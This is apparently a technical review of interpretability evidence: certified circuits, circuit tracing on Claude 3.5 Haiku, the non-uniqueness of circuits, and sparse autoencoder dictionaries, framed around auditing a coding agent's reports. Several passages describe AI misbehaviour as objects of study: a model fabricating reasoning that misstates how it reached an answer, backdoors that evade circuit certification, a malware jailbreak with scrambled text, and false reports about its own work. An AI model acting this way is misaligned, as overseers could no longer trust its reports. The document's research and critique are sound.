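| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
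| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the circuits from the certified search were necessarily input-robust, since the verifier had approved every removal. The usual search took less than a third of a second on average, but more than half of its circuits failed to match the network on some input very close to the images used to find them. These results exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

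The results for patching-robustness were similar. When the usual search replaced removed components with zeros or with their average values, 33% to 63% of its circuits passed, depending on the task. The certified search took up to 90 minutes. On CIFAR-10 it kept an average of 66 of the 72 filters, so those circuits simplify the network very little.

Circuits also have to be larger when the guarantee covers a larger region of inputs. The main MNIST experiment allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.01. With a limit of 0.05, the average certified circuit contained nearly 29 of the network's 31 neurons.

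The guarantee also depends on the tolerance. In the three classification tasks, Hadad and colleagues compared only the score for the correct class and let it differ from the network's by up to 2 points, or 5 for traffic signs. A circuit can meet that condition and still rank a different class first. On MNIST, they also tried requiring the correct class to stay ahead of the runner-up by at least half its original margin. Under this rule, 73% of the circuits from the usual search passed. The certified circuits needed 12 neurons on average, compared with 5 for the usual search.

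### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1. The network combines six components with XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. The components are *v*₁ = *x*₂, *v*₂ = *v*₃ = *x*₁, *v*₄ = *v*₅ = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, and *v*₆ = *x*₂ ⊕ *x*₂, which is always 0. Equal values cancel under XOR, so the network outputs *x*₂.

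| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the match | *v*₁, *v*₆ (*v*₁ is essential, but *v*₆ can go) |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the match | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ (but *v*₂ and *v*₃ can go together) |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the match | *v*₂, *v*₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No matching circuit has fewer components | *v*₁ |

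Stronger forms of minimality take more checks. For a network with 72 components, a single pass of removals needs 72 checks, while repeating passes until no more components can be removed may need 2,628. Even then the circuit may be only locally minimal, because adding a component can break a match, as when *v*₁ alone is correct but *v*₁ and *v*₂ together are not. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding a component cannot break a match if three conditions hold: the verifier certifies both kinds of robustness together, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching region also arises from some single input there. One pass then gives a subset-minimal circuit. The condition on mixtures is hard to meet, since activations in a real network tend to vary together.

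One way to search for the smallest matching circuit is to find groups of components whose removal breaks the match. Every matching circuit must contain at least one member of each group, which puts a lower limit on its size. In some runs on MNIST, the circuit found in a single pass was exactly as small as this limit, so no smaller matching circuit could exist.

In the toy network, the circuits {*v*₁} and {*v*₂, *v*₄} both match the network perfectly, neither contains a removable part, and they share no components. A certificate of agreement therefore cannot show that a circuit is the only correct account of how a network reaches its output.

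### Certifying that the search would find the same circuit

A circuit can also depend too heavily on the examples a researcher used to find it. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address this with a method that works with any search algorithm. They started with 50 images for each of 100 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each class, they ran the search on 1,000 random subsets, each made by dropping every image with probability 0.6. The method includes a component in the circuit if the evidence shows that more than 95% of such runs would select it, and certifies it as outside if the evidence shows that more than 95% would leave it out. It abstains on the rest, which also stay out of the circuit.

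According to their theorem, with 99.9% confidence, a decision to include or exclude a component stays the same for every set of examples within *r* edits of the original. An edit adds, removes or replaces one example. If *τ* is the voting threshold and *p* the probability of dropping an example, then

*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. An edited example can affect a run only if it survives the random deletion. The chance that none of *r* edited examples survives is *p*ʳ, so the edits can change a component's share of the vote by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. With *p* = 0.6, one edit could reduce a share of 95% to 55%, which is still a majority, but two could reduce it to 31%. The ImageNet certificates therefore cover a single edit.

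The proof supports slightly less than the theorem states. It guarantees that a component keeps its majority, but not that its share still reaches the 95% threshold. If the share fell to 55% and a researcher repeated the whole procedure on the edited examples, the method could abstain on that component, which would change the circuit.

Unlike Hadad and colleagues, Anani and colleagues also tested a text generator, OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 Small. In two of the three tasks, the model had to name the person who receives something in a sentence about two people, and in the third, continue a span of years. The certified circuits gave the right answer on every ordinary test prompt with 1% to 13% of the model's 32,491 connections, while circuits from the same search without certification needed 4% to 30%. The certificates cover between 8 and 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. The larger numbers are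 less impressive than they look because they come from dropping each prompt with probability 0.99. That leaves an average of one prompt per run, so any given edited prompt is rarely present to affect the result.

Circuits found without such precautions often change from one run to the next. Anani and colleagues repeated their procedure 40 times on the 100 ImageNet classes with different random seeds. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.973, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the ten least stable classes. The theorem does not cover this result. Because all 40 repetitions used the same images, the result shows that 1,000 runs are enough to settle most votes, but it provides little evidence about how the circuit would change with new photographs.

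A stable circuit may still differ from the network. At their best size, the ImageNet circuits classified 95% of images correctly, compared with 78% for the full network. On photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the figures were 94% and 7%. A circuit that is right where the network is wrong does not reproduce the network's behavior, though Anani and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign that certification removes misleading components. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always predicted that class would have scored 100%.

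### Agreement and good behaviour

Neither kind of certificate shows that a model behaves well. If a network mistakes stop signs for speed limit signs, a verifier can certify that a circuit with the same mistake matches the network, and a search that finds this circuit every time is stable.

A certificate of agreement can transfer a property from a circuit to its network. If the circuit's score stays more than *δ* below a limit throughout the region, the network's score stays below the limit too. However, to establish the agreement, the verifier has to process the full network with the copy attached, which is a larger problem than the network alone. A developer who can run that verification could usually verify the property on the network directly.

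The guarantee also covers only inputs inside the region. Components that respond only to a hidden trigger may do nothing near ordinary examples, so the search can remove them without changing the output there. The certified circuit would then look harmless even though the network contains a backdoor.

Proofs of agreement for text generators are also limited by the size of model that verifiers can handle, as Somani found with a model the size of GPT-2. The stability certificates avoid this limit because they only require running the search repeatedly. With stored intermediate results, 1,000 runs on an image network took about 2.4 times as long as one. Anani and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger language models and to models that handle both text and images, but they have not tested it on either. For image generators, the closest proofs are those for the competition's driving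 scenes, and they concern the pictures rather than any circuit.

### Certifying outputs without looking inside

A supplier who wants to guarantee a model's behaviour can certify its outputs without explaining how it produces them. *Lumos* (2025) describes the usual statistical method, which extends the calculation for tests with no failures to tests with some. Suppose the specification requires a safe response to at least 99% of prompts from a given distribution. If 996 of 1,000 responses were safe, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 98.98% to 99.89%. The model would narrowly miss the certificate because the lower bound is below 99%, even though 99.6% of the tested responses were safe.

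*BEAVER* (2025) removes part of this uncertainty by using the probabilities that a language model computes for each next token. The program builds a tree of possible responses to a prompt and tracks the probability of each branch. If responses with a total probability of 70% satisfy the property, responses with 5% violate it, and the rest are unexplored, the true probability of a satisfactory response lies between 70% and 95%. Further exploration narrows this range to a chosen tolerance. In tests with five open-weight models and three safety tasks, the program certified more prompts as risky than a sampling-based verifier did, with less computation. The bound for each prompt is certain, but extending it to a distribution of prompts requires statistical inference.

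Some bounds can show only that a model is dangerous. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) computes a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response to one fixed prompt. A high value is a reason to withhold the model, but a value near zero does not show that it is safe, because the true probability may be much higher.

Output certificates also become invalid easily. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the error of a model that checks another model's responses. The bound assumes that the weights, the sampling procedure, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the distribution of user prompts all stay the same. If any of these changes, the bound must be recomputed, and operators often edit system prompts.

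Despite these limits, an output certificate addresses the customer's concern more directly than a circuit certificate does. For a coding agent, it could establish that at least 99% of reports on tasks like those tested agree with the logs, although it would not show what the model knew when it wrote the reports that disagree. For the claim that a model "does not knowingly give false reports about its own work", a circuit certificate could establish at most that a named part of the model produces nearly the same report scores as the whole model on a stated set of inputs, whether or not the reports are true.

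## Circuit explanations without proof: how complete and how repeatable

Researchers find most circuits by experiment, without proving anything about them. They change parts of a network, measure the effect on the output and keep the parts that matter. This works even on commercial text generators, which are too large to verify formally. The result is a diagram, often with a faithfulness score. The diagram's value as evidence depends on how much of the model's computation it leaves out and on whether another analyst would have drawn the same one.

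### Finding a circuit by ablation

An attention module consists of several parallel attention heads. To search for a circuit, researchers usually treat every head and every MLP as a node, and draw an edge wherever one component's output can feed into another. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, 12 MLPs and 32,491 edges. Researchers also need a task whose answers they can score, most often indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The score is typically how much more strongly the model predicts "Mary" than "John".

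Activation patching takes three runs. The researcher runs the model on the original sentence, then on an altered one that lacks the crucial clue, for example because Alice hands over the drink. The final run repeats the original sentence, but with some components' activations copied from the altered run. Barez and colleagues define the importance of a set of components *S* for an input *x* as

*s* = *M*(*f*(*x*)) − *M*(*f*(*x* | *S* ← *h*)),

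where *f* is the model's output, *M* is the score and *h* stands for the copied activations. A large value means that the answer depended on those components. Copying in the other direction, from the original run into the altered one, tests whether they are enough to restore the answer.

A program called ACDC automates the search. It starts at the output and works backwards, patching one edge at a time and deleting every edge whose effect is below a threshold. This is slow because each edge needs a separate run. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects instead. It takes the difference between what an edge carries in the original run and in the altered run, and multiplies it by the gradient, the rate at which the score responds to a tiny change in that signal. This scores all the edges with two runs and one backward calculation. However, the estimate assumes that the score responds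 to large changes at the same rate as to tiny ones, which is often false. Other methods train an on-off switch for each edge. They usually find smaller circuits, but their results also depend on the randomness of the training.

Most of these methods average over many example prompts and return a single circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this assumes the model handles every example the same way. If the model used two mechanisms, the procedure could not report them separately. The circuits are also incomplete, and according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

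### Tracing a single response

A circuit made of heads and MLPs is hard to read because each does many unrelated jobs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic that uses smaller parts with readable labels. These parts are the features of a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a replacement model, whose steps are easier to follow than the original's.

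The replacement model's errors add up from layer to layer. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction at each layer to match the real MLP output. They also copy the attention patterns, which determine the positions the model takes information from, and hold them fixed. The corrected model then reproduces every output of the original on that prompt, but this is no evidence for the explanation because the corrections guarantee the match.

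With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum to which each earlier feature contributes its activation multiplied by a connection weight. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the words of the prompt to the next word of the response. The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so software removes the least influential parts. The default settings keep about a tenth of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. A researcher then labels the remaining features and groups those with related meanings.

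Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". A more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" also contributed. The researchers then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model represents the state as a separate step, because the researchers intervened on the model itself and not on its replacement.

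Another of their cases is closer to the coding agent's reports. The model had a target answer for the end of its written reasoning, and the graph showed it working backwards from that answer to invent an intermediate value that would lead there. The written reasoning was therefore a false account of how the model reached its answer, but someone reading only the text could have mistaken it for a real calculation.

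### What the graph leaves out

Without the corrections, the replacement model often predicts a different next token from the original. Ameisen and colleagues trained their best-performing transcoder, with 10 million features, on an 18-layer test model. The replacement's prediction matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The test was demanding because the researchers had excluded prompts on which the original predicted the wrong token or predicted with more than 80% confidence. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for the Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder, despite its 30 million features.

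Two scores describe how much of a graph consists of corrections. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and words of the prompt. The stricter replacement score measures how much of the influence on the response can be traced back to the prompt. In one representative graph, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. The replacement score should be lower, because a path of several steps can run into a correction at any of them. If 80% of the input is explained at each step, only 64% is explained over two steps.

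The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have arrows leading out but none leading in. They sometimes hide the whole explanation. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, using scrambled capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal. Attackers often use odd inputs like this one, so the graphs may be least informative for the inputs on which safety evidence is most needed.

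Fixing the attention patterns also hides other steps. In one example, a multiple-choice question asked when the Second World War ended, and the model chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that the model had picked up "B" from a feature marking the correct option, but not how it knew that 1945 was correct. The graphs also omit inactive features, although a response can depend on a feature being suppressed. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and turn off when it recognises a famous name.

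Feature labels can be wrong too. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature against all 10,000 possible additions, and they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had first assigned from sample texts. One feature they had labeled "the sum ends in 5" actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Few concepts that matter for safety allow such a complete check.

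Finally, the replacement model may produce the right output through a different computation than the original model. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read but less faithful if the original model builds up the signal step by step.

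To test for such differences, the researchers changed features and found a correlation of 0.72 between the graph's predictions of one feature's influence on another and the measured effects. One layer after a change, the replacement model responded much as the original did, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The tests in the case studies were also coarse because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. In the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the output was 91.

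Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they say even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Advances since 2025

Some of these gaps have narrowed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added explanations of the attention patterns to the graphs. Anthropic had already released tools that let outsiders produce graphs for models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Several other groups have since built their own versions, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs.

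The scores have also risen, at least on small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and for a Llama model with a billion weights. Training the Llama transcoder took 17 hours on one machine with eight GPUs. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion weights chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time. That is far above the 2025 figure of 50%, but the prompts came from the study's own narrow set of tasks.

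*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) classes the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, or how well the transcoder imitates the MLPs. A high score does not mean that the replacement model as a whole behaves like the original. To test that, researchers have to run it without corrections and compare the outputs. The study also finds that many transcoder features are little more than single neurons of the original model.

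*DifFRACT* (2026) extends circuit tracing beyond text to an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell]. It uses the more demanding kind of test, replacing all 32 MLPs with transcoders, leaving out the corrections, and comparing the resulting pictures with the originals on 512 prompts.

### Several explanations that all fit

Even a graph with no errors might not be the only one that fits. Hadad and colleagues designed a toy network to have two perfect circuits with no component in common. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for the same problem in trained networks. One of their networks computes the XOR of two inputs and has only two hidden layers of three neurons each, which makes it small enough to check every possible circuit.

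Many different circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own, and the researchers could assign logical operations to the neurons in any one of them in several ways, all consistent with the activations. They also started with an algorithm and searched the network for it. XOR can be computed in more than one way, such as by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". To test a candidate, the researchers changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the network's activations and compared the results. They tried two algorithms, and each passed perfectly at several places in the network.

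Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found much the same in GPT-2. After finding one circuit for indirect object identification, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. With the rest of the network switched off, each circuit gave the right name every time. Removing either one from the full network reduced accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing. Each circuit therefore looks both sufficient and necessary by the usual tests, and an analyst who had found one would have no reason to look for the other. The researchers also found a circuit with only three edges, and for each of those edges they found another good circuit that avoided it.

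In a popular kind of demonstration, removing a small group of neurons changes a model's answer. The interpretability company Goodfire asked Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, a riddle about *The Lion King*. Removing a particular group of 18 neurons changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons in such a group are necessary. Qwen3-32B was too large for the available hardware, so Yavuz used three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion weights.

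The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a simpler question, in this case "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Overwriting the whole group made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") to the final one ("Scar") in 28 of 32 cases, and overwriting 12 random neurons never did. But the whole group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that worked had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference.

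Such alternatives were more common when the model was unsure of its answer. They existed in 13 of 15 low-confidence cases and 4 of 13 high-confidence ones, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. The study is small, with 10 or 11 questions per model, and covers only subsets of neurons selected in advance. Groups elsewhere in the network might work as well.

A related experiment shows that an ablation can mislead by removing a constant signal the model depends on. Yavuz asked a model with 0.6 billion weights about capital cities and set 12 selected neurons to zero. The margin for the right answer fell by 27%, and the result carried over to new questions, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Most researchers would take this as evidence that the selected neurons help to recall the capital. But when Yavuz gave them the values they had on questions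 about other capitals, nothing changed. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they could hardly have carried information about a particular city.

Faithfulness scores cannot settle which explanation is better, because they too depend on the method. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of scoring the same circuit. The strict way keeps only the edges the search selected. The more common way keeps every outgoing edge of any component with a selected outgoing edge, which restores many edges the search had rejected. Restoring them raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

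### One behaviour, 15,840 analyses

Disagreement between analysts would matter a great deal if companies used circuits to document their systems for regulators, as EU law might encourage. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether competent analysts would file the same statement if they used the same software to study indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. The software came from a 2024 study by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, who found that seemingly insignificant choices strongly affect faithfulness scores.

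An analyst has to make seven choices: the objective that guides the search, the kind of ablation, the way of altering the sentences, the metric that evaluates the circuit, the threshold that determines its size, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed that selects them. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and fixed the analysis plan in advance. One of the seven search objectives crashed on the software's own standard task, which left six. Five of the seven ablation methods use altered sentences, which can be made in four ways, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of ablation and alteration. With four metrics, three thresholds, two wordings and five seeds, the total is 6 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840 specifications, each a complete set of choices.

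In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a statement suitable for technical documentation. Each statement gave the circuit's main location in the network (early, middle or late layers) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale did not use a language model to write the statements because its variability would have affected the results.

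The main measure is the chance that two specifications chosen at random lead to different statements:

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)),

where *N* is the number of specifications, *n* is the number that led to a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. The result was 73.2%. The commonest statement, with 41.1% of the specifications, was that the behaviour came from a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next, with 28.5%, attributed it to a sparse circuit in the late layers. A regulator who received both would have two contradictory accounts of the same model. Nor is the commonest one very informative. Judging by the published counts, about two thirds of the circuits behind it had 10,000 edges, nearly a third of the network.

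Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when such a statement is fit to file. Let π* be the share of specifications that lead to the commonest statement, and α the tolerance that a regulator accepts. The statement is filable if

π* ≥ 1 − α.

With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the specifications have to agree. The 41.1% in this study is far below that and the 90% and 95% that stricter tolerances would require. Mahale also tried a much simpler statement, intended for a person affected by a decision, with only two possible versions. The more common version reached 72.9%, which is still below 80%.

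To apply the rule, a provider would list every choice that a competent analyst could defend, cite a source for each, publish the program that produces the statement, and report π*. The regulator would not have to decide which analysis was right. But a provider could raise π* by leaving inconvenient options off the list, so an independent reviewer would need to check the list. A low π* is a good reason to reject a statement, but a high π* shows only that analysts would repeat it. For example, the statement that the model "uses attention heads and MLPs" would pass every time, even though it is uninformative.

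### How robust the disagreement is

Making everyone use the same option for one of the choices would help only a little:

| Choice that everyone makes in the same way | Pairs of statements that still differ |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Kind of ablation | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Way of altering the sentences | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
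| Random seed | 73.1% |

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Moving the boundaries between "sparse", "moderate" and "distributed" made little difference, and the disagreement rate stayed between 70% and 77%. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the rate fell to an average of 27.1%, still above the 20% limit set beforehand. That limit is stricter than the filability rule at its loosest, however, since a statement with a share of exactly 80% would differ in 32% to 36% of pairs. Circuits with 5,000 or more edges always led to the same statement, while among circuits of equal size with 2,000 edges or fewer, 34% to 58% of pairs differed.

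Mahale also compared the results with circuits drawn at random. At equal sizes, the discovered circuits disagreed in 27.5% of pairs and the random ones in 42.3%, so the search finds real structure in the network, but not enough for different analysts to agree on where it is. With all sizes pooled, the random circuits disagreed in 67.7% of pairs, less often than the discovered ones. That comparison is misleading because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every component of the network and so always leads to the same statement.

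The study covers only one small model from 2019 and one task. Mahale has planned a repeat on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. The surviving specifications are also unbalanced, because one of the four metrics accounts for 52% of them. Some of the circuits are hard to defend. Accuracy rose with circuit size from 51% to 95%, so the smallest circuits did no better than guessing between the two names, and a third of the 7,561 specifications gave circuits with only 10 edges. A careful analyst would probably not report a circuit that fails at its own task. The 73.2% figure may therefore overstate how much good analysts would disagree, by an unknown amount.

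### Equivalent circuits, fixed methods and a definition of faithfulness

Circuits that look different may describe the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, which are open research models, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. The task was to continue a repeated sequence by copying the token that had come next the first time. They kept the search method the same and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. Rare and common tokens led to different-looking circuits, but edges found with one kind also worked for the other. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Using the same tests, the researchers did find a difference in small networks they had trained to follow two separate rules, which shows that the tests can detect one.

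Mahale anticipated this reply. Equivalent circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts. In the GPT-2 study, any two circuits agreed on about 60% of prompts, almost exactly what their accuracies would produce by chance. They scored 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the test is weak for circuits that merely guess, which will agree only by chance, and for accurate circuits, which make so few errors that the score depends mostly on where those errors happen to fall. The result shows that the circuits fail on different prompts, but it is weaker evidence about whether they work in the same way when they succeed.

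Both studies could be right, since Makou and colleagues varied the input and Mahale mostly varied the method. Even if the different circuits were equivalent, that would not justify the filed statements. A statement that a behaviour comes from the late layers is about location, so it misleads if an equally good circuit lies in the early ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to carry out a task, and that researchers should stop presenting it as the mechanism.

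Another reply is that a standards body could prescribe the method. Engineers measure the hardness of steel by pressing a ball of a set size into it with a set force, and laboratories everywhere get comparable results. A standard for circuits would have to fix nearly every choice, because fixing only one makes little difference. Statements about circuits could then be repeatable, but only because everyone had agreed to make the same choices. Hardness figures are useful because long experience has shown how they relate to wear, but nobody has established a similar link between a standard circuit and a model's future behaviour.

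A standard could instead require analysts to show how much their results vary. Barez and colleagues propose repeating an analysis with different seeds, settings and paraphrases, comparing the circuit with random components of the same size, and reporting failures along with successes. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the edges that most runs select, which resembles the voting in certified circuits.

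Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that explanations have a definite target, because a network reaches its output through particular intermediate steps. They call an ideal account of those steps the "ur-explanation". Most faithfulness scores measure only whether the explanation and the network produce the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate values in the explanation to match the network's activations, layer by layer, on a stated set of inputs. This standard is better because it would expose a circuit that produces the right output through different steps from the network's.

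Even a well-defined standard of faithfulness may not single out one explanation. Both XOR algorithms in the study by Méloux and colleagues passed a test of intermediate values. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the reader's purpose and how much precision it requires.

Méloux and colleagues consider no longer requiring an explanation to be unique, and asking only that it predict a model's behaviour or help people control it. This seems more promising for safety. A supplier could state in advance how altering particular features will change an agent's report, and an auditor could run the test. The result would be informative even if other circuits could explain the same report. For the claim that a model "does not knowingly give false reports about its own work", a circuit explanation could at most support the statement that, in one traced report, features that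 appear to represent the real test results influenced what the model wrote. The evidence would be that altering those features changed the report as predicted.

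## Feature dictionaries: what is found and what is missed

Circuit tracing describes a model's computation in terms of features, so its attribution graphs can show only the concepts in the researchers' dictionary. Most dictionaries come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) or similar methods. Dictionaries leave out a great deal, and the usual quality scores do not measure how much. Some researchers once hoped to list every feature in a model this way, which might have let them check that the model will never lie, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) recall in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

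### Training and labelling a dictionary

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, with one number for each feature, and the decoder tries to rebuild *h* from that list:

*z* = *σ*(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc),  *ĥ* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec.

The function *σ* sets most of the numbers in *z* to zero. Each column of *W*_dec is a feature, which is a direction in activation space. The reconstruction *ĥ* is therefore a weighted sum of a few features, plus a constant. In one typical set-up, each activation of Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers, and the dictionary has 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active at a time. Dictionaries are this large because researchers suspect that networks represent many more concepts than they have dimensions, which can work as long as few concepts occur at once.

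Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature values, which penalizes using many features, and *λ* sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty also makes active features weaker than they should be, so newer designs limit the number of active features in other ways. TopK keeps only the *k* largest feature values for each activation. BatchTopK keeps an average of *k* per activation across a batch, so complicated inputs can use more. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size.

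*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that this objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering a particular structure is a separate goal. Nothing in the objective refers to concepts, but researchers hope that the most economical description of the activations will use the same concepts as the network.

The features also come without names. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a common procedure to label them. A language model read up to 15 of the passages that activated a feature most strongly and wrote a short description, such as "math expressions". A second model used the description to predict which of 100 other passages activated the feature, and half of them did. The share of correct predictions is the feature's interpretability score, and guessing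 would give 0.5. Because the inactive passages are chosen at random, a description that is much too broad can still score well. If a feature responded only to the name of one drug, the label "medicine" would sort nearly all the passages correctly.

### What explained variance leaves out

The standard measure of reconstruction is explained variance:

1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect. At 0.71, the SAE still makes 29% of the squared error that guessing the average would make. The score does not show which concepts are in that 29%, or whether the SAE built the rest from the right features.

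Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. Each feature was a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions, and each activation combined about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

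When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, counting a feature as recovered if its similarity to a learned one was above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly, while TopK recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about 3 in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in this version, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

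This happens because a missing feature adds to the average error roughly in proportion to how often it occurs. Missing the rarest feature adds about 1/20,000 as much error as missing the most common one. In this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE can reconstruct well while missing most of the features. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since a concept such as "hide the failed test" may hardly ever occur in the text used to train the SAE.

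The experiment assumes that features occur independently, but real features do not. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions. Its advantage may still be specific to artificial data, because TopK did little better on a real model than partly random versions of itself.

A feature needs the correct direction, and the encoder also has to activate it at the right time. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this with known features. In a well-trained SAE, 9% of the features that seemed to match a true feature never activated when the true feature was present, compared with 77% in a deliberately degraded SAE.

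### Dictionaries that are partly random

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real model, so researchers judge dictionaries by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an SAE that had been prevented from learning properly would fail those tests. They built three handicapped versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and never change. Training can adjust only what activates each feature.
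- With a frozen encoder, the pattern that activates each feature is random. Training can adjust only the activation threshold and the feature's direction.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can turn by at most 37 degrees.

The main results are for Gemma-2-2B:

| Test | What it measures | Trained SAE | Best partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
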